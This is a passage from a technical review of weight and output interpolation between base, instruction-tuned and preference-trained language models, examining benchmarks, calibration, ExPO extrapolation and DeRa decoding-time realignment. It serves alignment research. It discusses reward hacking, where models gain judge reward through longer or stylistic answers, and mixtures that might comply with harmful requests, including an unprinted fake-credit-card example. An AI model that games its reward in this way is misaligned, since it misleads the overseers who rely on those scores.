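The mixtures seem coherent, since some did well on two benchmarks where a broken model would do badly. On SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts groups' answers to survey questions, the best mixture scored 20.4, against 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the chat model. On NoveltyBench, which asks for several different answers to open-ended prompts, some Gemma-3-12B mixtures gave useful answers that were more varied than the chat model's.

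### Confidence also changes with λ

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

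ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident in 60 of them and gets 45 right, which is 75%. It is 50% confident in the other 40 and gets 20 right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

Every chat model that Hu and colleagues tested was much worse calibrated on MMLU-Pro than its base model. For Gemma-3-12B, the calibration error was 0.024 in the base model and 0.533 in the chat model. The chat model's accuracy was 39.8%, so an error that large means it was on average about 93% confident in its answers. In linear mixtures of the two models, the error rose steadily from 0.078 at λ = 0.1 to 0.431 at λ = 0.9.

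The mixtures also differ in calibration, which could affect their susceptibility to harmful fine-tuning. When a model gives an answer almost no probability, fine-tuning on that answer initially makes a stronger correction than it would in a less certain model. Overconfident and underconfident models might therefore respond differently to the same harmful data, even if they were equally aligned.

Researchers could control for this with temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Hu and colleagues note that this changes confidence without changing the order of the answers. Fine-tuning a mixture with and without this adjustment would show whether confidence matters.

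### Going beyond the chat model

Hu and colleagues also extrapolated Gemma-3-12B past its chat weights:

| λ | MMLU-Pro | BBH | MATH Level 5 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.8 | 63.3 | 55.8 | 77.1 |
| 1.1 | 38.4 | 62.8 | 55.1 | 75.4 |
| 1.2 | 36.7 | 61.7 | 52.8 | 71.4 |
| 1.5 | 29.5 | 57.2 | 33.9 | 58.8 |
| 2 | 11.6 | 31.7 | 0.6 | 10.4 |

At λ = 2, the model's MMLU-Pro score is close to the 10% that guessing would give, and the model follows fewer instructions than the base model. Hu and colleagues call the decline catastrophic and restrict the rest of their work to λ between 0 and 1.

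That describes λ = 2 well, but the loss at λ = 1.1 is under 2 points on each of these tests. A small extrapolation might be usable in an experiment if it made the model measurably more aligned, but they did not test whether it does. They also extrapolated only this one model, and extrapolation has improved some other models after preference training.

The MMLU-Pro score also starts to fall before λ = 1, at around λ = 0.4, so the chat model already scores below the peak.

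### Erratic scores for instruction following

One set of results looks wrong. These are the IFEval scores of the Qwen2.5-7B mixtures:

| λ | Linear | Spherical |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31.1 | 31.6 |
| 0.2 | 23.1 | 35.5 |
| 0.3 | 43.3 | 40.7 |
| 0.4 | 27.0 | 44.9 |
| 0.5 | 50.1 | 51.4 |
| 0.6 | 32.7 | 53.4 |
| 0.7 | 34.0 | 55.8 |
| 0.8 | 36.4 | 58.0 |
| 0.9 | 56.9 | 56.8 |

On instruction following, the two methods agree to within 3 points at four values of λ, but the linear mixture scores 12 to 22 points lower at the other five. At those five values, the methods still agree to within 0.2 points on MMLU-Pro and about 2 points on MATH. A tiny difference in weights seems unlikely to cause such a large drop in instruction following at λ = 0.4 and 0.6 but not at 0.5.

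At λ = 0.5, linear and spherical mixing give the same weights apart from a scale factor, which is very close to 1 when the angle is small. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the two midpoint mixtures have identical accuracy and calibration error on all three multiple-choice tests, but their IFEval scores are 20.0% and 24.8%. For Qwen2.5-3B, the two midpoints match on every measure, including IFEval.

The most likely explanation is that something other than the weights differed between runs, such as the prompt format or the rule for when the model stops writing. This is an inference from the scores, and Hu and colleagues don't discuss the irregularity. If this is right, some IFEval scores are off by 20 points for reasons unrelated to alignment or ability.

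### What the ToxiGen scores measure

Hu and colleagues ran two safety tests on mixtures of base and chat weights, made separately for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, so a lower score is safer. They describe ToxiGen as a measure of generative toxicity, on which a higher score is safer.

| λ | Gemma ToxiGen | Gemma WMDP | Qwen ToxiGen | Qwen WMDP |
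|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

WMDP scores hardly change, which fits the flat MMLU-Pro scores. Post-training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, including hazardous knowledge. WMDP doesn't measure whether the model would share that knowledge when asked.

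The ToxiGen scores appear to show a sharp threshold in alignment. Gemma's score stays at its base level for half the path, climbs to 58, then jumps to 86. Qwen's score doesn't improve until the final step.

However, the test probably measures how well a model recognizes toxic text, not how much of it the model writes. *Eureka* (2024), an evaluation of large models, explains that ToxiGen can be used to test either the text a model generates or its ability to classify statements as toxic or neutral. Hu and colleagues used a standard evaluation package, the LM Evaluation Harness, and its documentation describes the *ToxiGen* task as classifying text as hateful or not. The score would then be the share of statements that the model labels correctly.

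The scores support this reading. Gemma's base model and its first three mixtures all score exactly 43.2. GPT-2 XL, a much older and weaker model, gets the same score in TrustyAI's *Toxicity Measurement*, a tutorial that uses the same package. Models this different could easily match if they all gave one answer to every statement and 43.2% of the statements had that answer as their label. A model that always gave the opposite answer would then score 56.8.

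Gemma's base model therefore probably gives nearly the same answer to every statement. The rise from 43 to 58 may be little more than a switch from mostly giving one answer to mostly giving the other. The Qwen mixtures, which all score between 57.8 and 59.3, may give that other answer throughout. Checking this would require the individual answers, which the published scores don't include.

Even a real improvement on this test would be hard to count as better alignment, because recognising hate speech mostly requires comprehension, and a cautious model can do worse at it. *Eureka* found that Claude models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B scored well below several other models, largely because they often refused to classify the statements. TrustyAI treats a lower score as safer, the opposite of Hu and colleagues' interpretation.

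### Is the jump at the end real?

The chat models score far higher on ToxiGen than the mixtures at λ = 0.9. This gap could reflect a real threshold in the last tenth of the path from base to chat weights. It could also arise if Hu and colleagues tested the original chat models differently from the mixtures, for example by using a chat template, the prompt format from post-training. They don't report which models, if any, they tested with a template, so the template explanation is an inference.

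Several other scores also jump between λ = 0.9 and the chat model. Llama 3.1's spherical mixtures improve slowly on IFEval, from 14.4% at λ = 0.1 to 39.2% at λ = 0.9, while the chat model scores 73.0%. Their calibration error on MMLU-Pro stays between 0.048 and 0.064 up to λ = 0.9, then rises to 0.191 in the chat model. Qwen2.5-7B's MATH score rises from 35.8% to 49.0% in the last step, after gaining only 13 points over the previous nine steps.

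It would be a coincidence for knowledge questions, maths problems and hate speech labels all to have a threshold in the same tenth of the path, in model families from different companies. If the original chat models were tested differently from the mixtures, the jump would always appear there, because λ = 1 is the only point that uses an original chat model.

Gemma-3-12B complicates this explanation. Its IFEval score rises by only 2 points in the last step and its MATH score doesn't rise at all, although one might expect a missing template to lower both. The extrapolated models are also edited, yet at λ = 1.1 the calibration error on MMLU-Pro is 0.548, close to the chat model's 0.533 and somewhat above the roughly 0.51 that the trend in the mixtures would predict. Either Gemma really changes just before λ = 1, or the extrapolated models had the same test settings as the chat model.

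A difference in testing seems the better explanation for Llama and Qwen, while either explanation is plausible for Gemma. A simple check would be to run the chat weights through the mixing software at λ = 1 and test the result exactly like the other mixtures. The weights would be unchanged, so any drop from 86 on ToxiGen would have to come from the testing. Mixtures at λ = 0.95 and 0.99 would show whether any remaining change is gradual.

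### Are mixtures at least as safe as the base model?

In Hu and colleagues' tests, all nine Qwen mixtures score below the base model on ToxiGen, by 1.0 to 2.5 points. On WMDP, all nine Gemma mixtures and six of the nine Qwen mixtures show more hazardous knowledge than their base models. These results don't quite fit the paper's statement that no mixture is less safe than the base model. The paper also states that mixing adds no new risk because anyone can already download the base model.

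These differences are small, and the Qwen shortfall could easily be noise, since TrustyAI's run of ToxiGen had a standard error of 1.6 points. More seriously, the argument considers only what a model is willing to do. A mixture that complied with harmful requests as readily as the base model but reasoned as well as the chat model would be more useful to an attacker than either model. At λ = 0.5, Gemma-3-12B already solves 43% of the hardest MATH problems, compared with 16% for the base model. Hu and colleagues did not measure refusals, so whether it also complies with harmful requests is unknown.

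### Matching capability on a single benchmark

Researchers sometimes choose λ to keep the score on one benchmark steady. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, trained models to keep giving safe answers when noise disturbs their activations. They then mixed each trained model with its original. They used the largest share of the trained model, up to 0.5, that kept accuracy within 5 percentage points on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. The chosen share ranged from 0.1 to 0.5.

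For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, CommonsenseQA accuracy fell slightly, from 68% to 66%, while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 41% to 50%. The average success rate of the noise attack at the model's weakest layers fell from 40% to 19%. Gu and colleagues describe general performance as stable to within 5 points, but GSM8K accuracy rose by 9. This improvement did no harm to their aim of making the model sturdier, but it would be a confounder in a study of how alignment affects susceptibility.

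Such a rule can miss large changes in capability. Every linear mixture of Gemma-3-12B's base and chat weights, and the chat model itself, scores within 5 points of the base model on MMLU-Pro. Capability would therefore count as fixed along the whole path, even though MATH accuracy more than triples along it.

A rule based on several tests, such as the 5-point average limit that Domingues and colleagues use, is much stricter. If we treat MMLU-Pro, MATH and IFEval as rough equivalents of their three tests, only the last fifth of the path would pass. The mixture at λ = 0.8 averages 3.7 points below the chat model, which is within the limit, but the drop at λ = 0.7 is already 8.4 points.

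Within that range, the mixture at λ = 0.9 scores within about 2 points of the chat model on all five benchmarks. If the two also differed in alignment, they would be a good pair to fine-tune on the same harmful data. Llama 2's safety basin gives some reason to doubt that they differ, since mixtures close to its chat weights refused about as reliably as the chat model.

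## Mixing and extrapolating weights before and after preference training

Some of the rise in benchmark scores between base and chat weights probably comes from learning to follow instructions. Developers usually do instruction tuning before preference training, so researchers can avoid this confound by mixing the instruction-tuned model (λ = 0) with the preference-trained model made from it (λ = 1). Both already follow instructions, so the difference between their weights should mostly reflect what preference training added.

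The shorter path also leaves out any damage from instruction tuning. *Disperse-Then-Merge* (2024) reports that scores on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks tend to fall late in instruction tuning. On a path from the base model, this loss would blend with the effects of preference training.

However, two models that both follow instructions can still differ in ability. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) study mixtures of "instruct" and "thinking" models in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*. Any such mixture would change how the model reasons, whatever its effect on alignment.

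### Reward models, RLHF and DPO

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. A reward model learns to give each answer a score r, so that the scores predict the labels:

P(answer 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If the reward model scores one answer a point higher than another, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer is 73%. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, often with a penalty of strength β for departing from the starting model's outputs.

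Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It minimises

loss = −log σ(β·[log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

Here w is the preferred answer and l the rejected one, π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the same probability for the starting model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one.

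### The alignment tax

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested this shorter path on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small model with public pretraining data. They tuned it on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and then trained it on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. In each round of their main method, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, and they trained it on the answer to each prompt that the reward model scored highest.

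As the reward rose over ten rounds, the model got worse at reading comprehension and at translating French into English. Its common-sense scores rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this loss of existing abilities the alignment tax. Capability can therefore change even along a path between two models that both follow instructions.

They then compared several ways of limiting the loss:

| Method | How it works | Settings |
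|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Ends training sooner | After 2, 4, 6 or 8 rounds |
| Weight penalty | Penalises distance from the starting weights | Ten strengths, of two kinds |
| LoRA | Restricts the weight change to a limited number of patterns | Ranks from 16 to 512 |
| Distillation | Penalises differences from the starting model's outputs | Three strengths |
| Mixing | Averages the weights from before and after RLHF | λ from 0 to 1 |

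All of these methods reduced the tax but also lowered reward somewhat. Lin and colleagues plotted reward against benchmark scores for each method and found that mixing gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others. Mixing also did better than a stronger β penalty in a separate comparison using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

Another approach, experience replay, adds pretraining text back into the training data. Mixing weights worked better than replay on common sense and translation, but worse on reading. Replay used at most about 1.6 billion of 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text), or 0.13%, so it probably missed much of what the model had learned. The paper gives the share as 0.03%, which matches the size of the preference data alone.

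At a given reward, a mixture keeps more of the model's old abilities than an early-stopped model does. This helps an experiment on alignment because capability stays closer to fixed. But weaker training produces an early-stopped model, so a mixture with the same reward and a different reading score does not match the result of weaker training.

The paper is also unclear about which mixtures worked best. In its formula, the coefficient is the RLHF model's share of the mixture, as λ is here. Yet the paper reports that a coefficient of 0.2 reduced the tax without loss of alignment performance. A model with only a fifth of the RLHF change would be unlikely to keep all of the reward, so that result may describe λ = 0.8.

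### Overlapping features

Why would averaging preserve so much? Lin and colleagues offer an argument based on features, the properties of an input that a model uses to classify it. Suppose two models use n features each and share n_o of them, and each feature fails with probability p. For two similar tasks, they show that averaging changes accuracy by

F((1−p)·√2·n / √(n + n_o)) − F((1−p)·√n)

where F is a function that rises with its input. The first term is the accuracy that a single model would have with 2n²/(n + n_o) features. If each model has 20 features and they share none, the average does as well as a model with 40. If they share 10, it does as well as one with about 27, and if they share all 20, averaging gains nothing. Different features are less likely to fail together.

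In this theory, averaging has no effect when the tasks have no answers in common, because one model's features carry no information about the other's task. Lin and colleagues suggest that alignment and ordinary language tasks have more in common in a network's early layers, where both need good representations of words. If so, averaging those layers should help most.

They tested this by splitting the model's 26 layers into three blocks and mixing one block at a time, leaving the other two at their RLHF weights. Mixing only the first eight layers improved the reward and the benchmark scores. They saw the same pattern in models trained with DPO and PPO.

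This supports the prediction about early layers, but the theory leaves much of the result unexplained. In the theory, averaging never lowers accuracy on either task, yet mixing whole models lowered reward. The theory also describes one-layer classifiers trained separately, whereas an RLHF model starts from the instruction-tuned model's weights. The two models may therefore share most of their features, in which case the predicted gain is small.

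### One coefficient or several

The results for separate blocks led to a method called Adaptive Model Averaging, which gives each block k its own coefficient:

θₖ = λₖ·θₖ,after + (1−λₖ)·θₖ,before

The method holds the average coefficient fixed and adjusts the individual ones to make high-reward answers from the RLHF model as probable as possible. This gave a better trade-off than a single coefficient. Using six or nine blocks instead of three raised the reward further but lowered reading scores, probably because the additional coefficients let the mixture overfit to the reward.

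With three blocks, each with its own λ, every mixture is a point in a cube. One corner is the model before RLHF, and the opposite corner is the model after it. Using the same λ for all three blocks keeps the mixture on the diagonal between them, but infinitely many other paths connect the two corners. Two mixtures with the same average λ can differ in reward and ability, so "half aligned" can describe more than one model.

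An experimenter could use this freedom to look for mixtures with equal capability but different rewards. They would need a broad set of tests, because coefficients chosen for one ability can leave the model weak in another. When Lin and colleagues used the existing method AdaMerging to tune 26 coefficients for reading comprehension, the resulting model did poorly on common sense.

### Going past the preference-trained model

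Lin and colleagues kept λ between 0 and 1. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, went beyond 1 with a method they call ExPO:

θ_new = θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

The instruction-tuned weights are θ₀ and the preference-trained weights are θ₁, so λ = 1 + α. The method moves the weights further in the direction that preference training moved them, without more training.

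Their argument treats alignment as a number Ω(θ) that depends smoothly on the weights. For a short enough step, the slope at θ₁ predicts the change:

Ω(θ₁ + αΔθ) ≈ Ω(θ₁) + α·∇Ω(θ₁)·Δθ

Here Δθ is θ₁ − θ₀ and ∇Ω is the direction in which alignment rises fastest. If alignment is still rising along Δθ when training ends, another small step in that direction should raise it further.

The first-order argument depends on that condition. Suppose alignment along the line were 3λ − 2λ². It would be 0 before preference training and 1 after it, but it would peak at λ = 0.75 and be falling at λ = 1. Zheng and colleagues assume alignment rises all the way from λ = 0 to λ = 1, and think training usually stops short of the best point because of the penalty for drift and the noisy reward signal.

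They tested twelve released models. For each one, they chose λ between 1.1 and 1.5 using a reward model that had not been used in that model's training. They could not include Llama, Gemma or Qwen because the developers had not released the instruction-tuned versions.

The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a GPT-4 baseline. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Each cell below gives the score before and after extrapolation, in percent.

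| Model | λ | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K (school maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-alpha | 1.3 | 6.7 → 10.6 | 10.0 → 13.6 | 14.0 → 28.3 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 1.1 | 10.2 → 11.1 | 13.2 → 14.0 | 11.4 → 27.3 |
| Starling-7B-alpha | 1.2 | 15.0 → 18.2 | 18.3 → 19.5 | 62.3 → 61.6 |
| Starling-7B-beta | 1.5 | 26.6 → 29.6 | 25.8 → 26.4 | 66.6 → 65.7 |
| Snorkel-7B | 1.3 | 24.7 → 28.8 | 24.0 → 26.4 | 36.1 → 34.8 |
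| Llama-3-8B-iter | 1.3 | 29.2 → 32.7 | 36.0 → 37.8 | 67.3 → 59.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 1.5 | 3.8 → 5.2 | 4.0 → 4.3 | 30.4 → 31.2 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1.5 | 20.5 → 28.1 | 18.3 → 22.7 | 27.1 → 30.5 |
| InternLM2-20B | 1.5 | 36.1 → 46.2 | 24.9 → 27.2 | 61.3 → 62.8 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 1.5 | 8.5 → 11.5 | 10.2 → 11.7 | 27.3 → 26.7 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-13B | 1.5 | 11.2 → 15.6 | 15.5 → 17.6 | 38.3 → 38.8 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-70B | 1.5 | 15.4 → 23.0 | 21.2 → 25.7 | 62.6 → 59.4 |

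All twelve win rates rose, by 4.4 points on average. Correcting for length reduced the average gain to 2.1 points, so about half of the improvement may come from longer answers.

No model's score on MMLU, which tests knowledge, changed by more than 0.8 points. This fits the view in *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2025), the published version of the paper, that preference training usually adds no new knowledge. Scores on GSM8K, a maths benchmark, changed more. Llama-3-8B-iter lost almost 8 points, while both Zephyr models at least doubled their scores. A λ of 1.1 is unlikely to have improved Zephyr-7B-beta's maths that much. It seems likelier that the model changed how it writes its final answers, which the grading software has to extract.

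### Extrapolating from less training

Zheng and colleagues also trained a version of Zephyr with DPO on different shares of UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 preference pairs. They then searched for the best λ for each resulting model. The training step counts below follow from the amount of data and the batch size of 128.

| Data used | Steps | Best λ | λ × steps | Length-controlled win rate | Reward |
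|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 | 26 | about 620 | 9.1 → 14.7 | 3.13 → 4.79 |
| 10% | 48 | 9 | about 430 | 10.4 → 16.3 | 3.59 → 5.82 |
| 20% | 95 | 3.5 | about 330 | 12.9 → 21.3 | 4.37 → 6.08 |
| 40% | 191 | 1.5 | about 290 | 14.6 → 16.6 | 5.30 → 5.80 |
| 100% | 477 | 1.3 | about 620 | 17.3 → 20.2 | 5.66 → 5.81 |

The extrapolated model trained on a tenth of the data came within a point of the fully trained model on length-controlled win rate. The one trained on a fifth of the data beat the fully trained model, even when that model was also extrapolated.

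The best λ varies twentyfold across these runs, but λ multiplied by the number of training steps varies only about twofold. The number of steps is a crude proxy for distance in weight space, but this suggests that λ = 26 may not move the weights very far when training has barely changed them. How far a given λ moves the weights depends on the pair of models.

These runs also suggest that training does not move the weights in a straight line. If it did, the models trained on 20% and 100% of the data would lie on the same line from the starting model, and the best reward along that line would be the same for both. The best reward was 6.08 for one and 5.81 for the other. Some of the gap could come from the separate runs using different data, but extrapolating a partly trained model clearly need not recover the fully trained one.

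Weights may move in a straighter line during other kinds of training. Wei, Zhu and colleagues extrapolated weights from the early part of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In three models, the extrapolated versions matched or beat the versions produced by further training on the MATH benchmark. This is encouraging for anyone who wants edited models to resemble trained ones. It also shows that extrapolation can increase capability if the training was already doing so.

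### Longer answers

Extrapolation amplifies whatever preference training changed, including unwanted habits. In UltraFeedback, the preferred answers average 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277, so a model can learn to write longer answers as a shortcut to being preferred.

In the model trained on 40% of the data, even a very small extrapolation made answers much longer without a lasting gain in reward. Answers of about 500 to 600 tokens usually earned the highest rewards. When Zheng and colleagues raised the learning rate or trained for longer on the 20% sample, the model scored higher before extrapolation but gained less from it, and its answers quickly grew longer.

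Answer length could confound a fine-tuning experiment too. Longer answers have more room for harmful content, and a judge may rate them differently. Researchers would need to compare answer lengths across values of λ before attributing a difference in measured misalignment to alignment rather than length.

### Why extrapolation fails on the longer path

The same λ can have very different effects on the two paths. At λ = 1.5, Gemma-3-12B lost about 10 points on MMLU-Pro when Hu and colleagues extrapolated from its base weights through its chat weights. None of the seven models that Zheng and colleagues extrapolated to λ = 1.5 lost more than 0.5 points on MMLU, though the two studies used different models and tests.

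The distance between the two original models is one possible explanation. A slope predicts the effect of a small step well, but curvature matters more as the step grows. Suppose moving a distance s past λ = 1 changes alignment by s − s²/2. If the models are 0.2 units apart, going to λ = 1.5 is a move of 0.1, and alignment rises by 0.095. If they are 5 units apart, the same λ is a move of 2.5, and alignment falls by 0.625.

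Zheng and colleagues assume that preference training changes the weights only slightly, partly because of the β penalty, but they don't report how far the weights moved. The penalty directly limits changes in the model's outputs, not its weights.

Another possible explanation, which Zheng and colleagues prefer, is the direction of the weight change. When they extrapolated from a Mistral base model through its instruction-tuned version, with λ between 1.1 and 1.5, the reward fell. They suggest that instruction tuning doesn't optimise for human preferences, so there is no reason to expect a gain from going further in that direction. Extrapolating between two separately trained chat models didn't help either, even when both came from the same base model.

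Both explanations could be right. Researchers could distinguish them by extrapolating the same distance past an instruction-tuned model and past a preference-trained one. If reward still falls in the first case and rises in the second, distance can't be the whole explanation.

### What a reward score means for alignment

In these experiments, "better aligned" mostly means that a reward model or a judge gives the answers higher scores. Style can raise these scores. *WARM*, a paper on averaging reward models, notes that human raters often go by simple features such as length, bullet points and politeness. A language model can then get more reward without getting better at what the raters really wanted, which is called reward hacking.

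Using an AI judge doesn't remove the problem. GPT-4 labelled the preferences in UltraFeedback, and versions of GPT-4 also judged AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, the other test of answer quality that Zheng and colleagues used. Higher scores for models trained on that data therefore partly reflect how well they have learned GPT-4's preferences.

There is some evidence of a broader improvement. All twelve extrapolated models scored higher on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The average gain was about 2 points, though three models gained 0.2 points or less.

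The data that Lin and colleagues used covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, and a single reward score can rise because of either one. A mixture with a higher reward may therefore be more helpful but no more likely to refuse. One response would be to vary helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Liu's *PEO* (2025) describes a method that first trains separate aspects of preference, then interpolates between the results and extrapolates from there.

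Neither Lin and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues measured how often their edited models complied with harmful requests. Zheng and colleagues warn that more useful models could help people with malicious requests, and that models still need safety training before release. A model at λ = 1.5 might answer a request for a virus more fully and clearly than the original, and a judge that scored only helpfulness would prefer its answer.

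## Mixing outputs to check what an intermediate model represents

A weight mixture at λ = 0.5 is halfway between two sets of weights, but it may not behave like a half-aligned model. One way to check is to compare it with a model preference-trained with a larger β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Training a separate model for every level of alignment takes a lot of compute. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) proved in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* that, under ideal conditions, mixing the outputs of two existing models gives the same result as retraining. Their method, DeRa, therefore provides a standard for judging weight mixtures without the compute needed for retraining.

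### Why mixing outputs can replace retraining

Preference training of this kind looks for the model π that maximises

average reward − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

Here π_ref is the starting model, or reference model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the answers y that π gives. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as π favours answers that are unlikely under π_ref. For any prompt, the best possible π has a known formula:

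π_aligned(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing by the total over all answers gives the actual probabilities. A high reward r makes an answer more likely, and a larger β weakens that effect.

Now replace β with β/λ, so that λ = 0.5 doubles the penalty:

π_new(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·[exp(r(y)/β)]^λ

By the earlier formula, exp(r(y)/β) is proportional to π_aligned(y)/π_ref(y). Substituting this gives

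π_new(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1−λ)·π_aligned(y)^λ

The reward has dropped out. Two models are enough to work out what training with any other penalty would have produced.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a refusal and a harmful reply. The reference model refuses 50% of the time and the aligned model 90%.

| λ | Penalty | Refusal | Harmful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 50% | 50% |
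| 0.5 | 2β | 75% | 25% |
| 1 | β | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | β/2 | 98.8% | 1.2% |

At λ = 0.5, the two terms are √(0.5 × 0.9) = 0.67 and √(0.5 × 0.1) = 0.22, a ratio of 3 to 1.

If the reference model instead refuses 1% of the time and the aligned model 99%, the formula gives 9% at λ = 0.25, 50% at λ = 0.5 and 91% at λ = 0.75. Perfectly retrained models would also follow this S-shaped curve, so the sudden change in refusal between Llama 2's base and chat weights is not by itself a sign that the mixtures are unnatural.

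The proof assumes one reward and one penalty, but developers make chat models in several stages. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with an earlier result that any fine-tuned model is optimal for some reward, namely β·log(π_tuned/π_ref). The formula then applies to any pair of models, including base and chat. But this reward is derived from the finished model, and it may not resemble anything the developers trained for.

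The mixture also has a weaker interpretation that doesn't assume a reward. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) proves that, for λ between 0 and 1, the mixture minimizes the weighted sum of KL divergences to the two original models. For a base and chat pair, this makes the mixture a sensible compromise, but not a prediction about training.

### Whole answers and single tokens

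The formula is exact for whole answers, but using it means adding up probabilities over every possible answer, which is impractical. DeRa applies it to one token at a time instead:

next-token probabilities = softmax[(1−λ)·h_ref + λ·h_aligned]

Each h is a list of logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens, and softmax turns them into probabilities.

Token-by-token mixing is approximate because it chooses each token without considering what comes later. Suppose both models open with "Yes" half the time and "No" half the time. After "No", they continue identically. After "Yes", the reference model gives harmful instructions 90% of the time and a safe alternative 10% of the time, while the aligned model does the reverse. At λ = 0.5, token-by-token mixing opens with "Yes" 50% of the time and gives harmful instructions 25% of the time. The exact mixture gives less weight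 to answers on which the models disagree, so it opens with "Yes" 37.5% of the time and gives harmful instructions 18.75% of the time.

Mixing token by token can introduce a large error. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to get GPT-2 to name people who are both physicists and authors by multiplying the probabilities it gave after "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Token-by-token mixing favoured bland endings such as "a great guy" over "Carl Sagan". They then scored the same 200 endings with a prompt that asked directly for a physicist and author. Those scores had a correlation of 0.958 with whole-answer mixing, but only 0.090 with token-by-token mixing.

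That is a hard case, because the two prompts call for different answers. A model and its preference-trained version probably agree on most tokens, which would make the error smaller.

### How closely mixtures match retrained models

Real training also falls short of the optimum, so the approximation needs an experimental test. Liu and colleagues trained models with several penalty strengths and compared each with the corresponding mixture.

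The first test used T5-small, a model trained to summarise news articles. The reward depended only on whether the summary's length was between 40 and 50. Mixtures and retrained models received similar rewards at each λ and produced similar ranges of lengths. Summary quality fell in both as the length reward rose, so the mixtures also reproduced a side effect of the training.

The second test used a larger T5 model on Reddit posts, with λ from 0.5 to 10. Google's PaLM 2 picked the better of two summaries for each of 1,000 posts. Mixtures and retrained models had similar win rates, even when λ was well above 1.

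Liu and colleagues also checked how often each model gave a higher average log-probability per token to the summary that people had preferred. Mixtures matched retrained models less well on this measure, with results that were close at small λ but diverged as λ rose past 1. A judge who sees only finished summaries can miss such differences. *DeRaDiff* (2026), which applies the same formula to image generators, also reports the most stable results for λ between 0 and 1.

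Mixing outputs can also substitute for longer training. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) extrapolates logits from two points in a reinforcement learning run to predict those of a later one. The extrapolated model averaged 46.7% on four reasoning benchmarks, while the model trained for longer averaged 44.8%. The scores are close, but the difference shows that the extrapolation does not exactly reproduce the longer-trained model.

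None of these comparisons measured refusal. The closest evidence is a single example from Zephyr-7B, in which a user asks how to make a fake credit card. At λ = 0 the model gave steps. At λ = 1/6 it condemned crime but still offered a general overview, an answer that a keyword scorer could count as a refusal. At λ = 1 it warned against the idea, and at λ = 10 the text began to break down.

Liu and colleagues also retrained Zephyr with the penalty doubled from β = 0.1 to β = 0.2, which corresponds to λ = 0.5. MT-Bench scores for conversation are out of 10, and the other scores are percentages.

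| Model | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned (λ = 0) | not reported | 43.6 | 61.4 | 36.5 |
| Retrained (λ = 0.5) | 7.23 | 54.7 | 61.8 | 30.0 |
| Original Zephyr (λ = 1) | 7.37 | 57.5 | 61.1 | 12.7 |

The retrained model has about 80% of the original's gain on TruthfulQA but only 27% of the original's loss on GSM8K. "Half aligned" describes the penalty here, and any given behaviour can be more or less than halfway.

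This result puts two conditions for a dose of alignment in conflict, that the mixture resemble a weakly trained model and that capability stay fixed. If weaker training leaves a model better at maths, a mixture can't meet both. Some of the GSM8K gap may come from how the models format their answers, as probably happened with the extrapolated Zephyr models, but the conflict would remain wherever preference training changes real ability.

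### Mixing outputs compared with mixing weights

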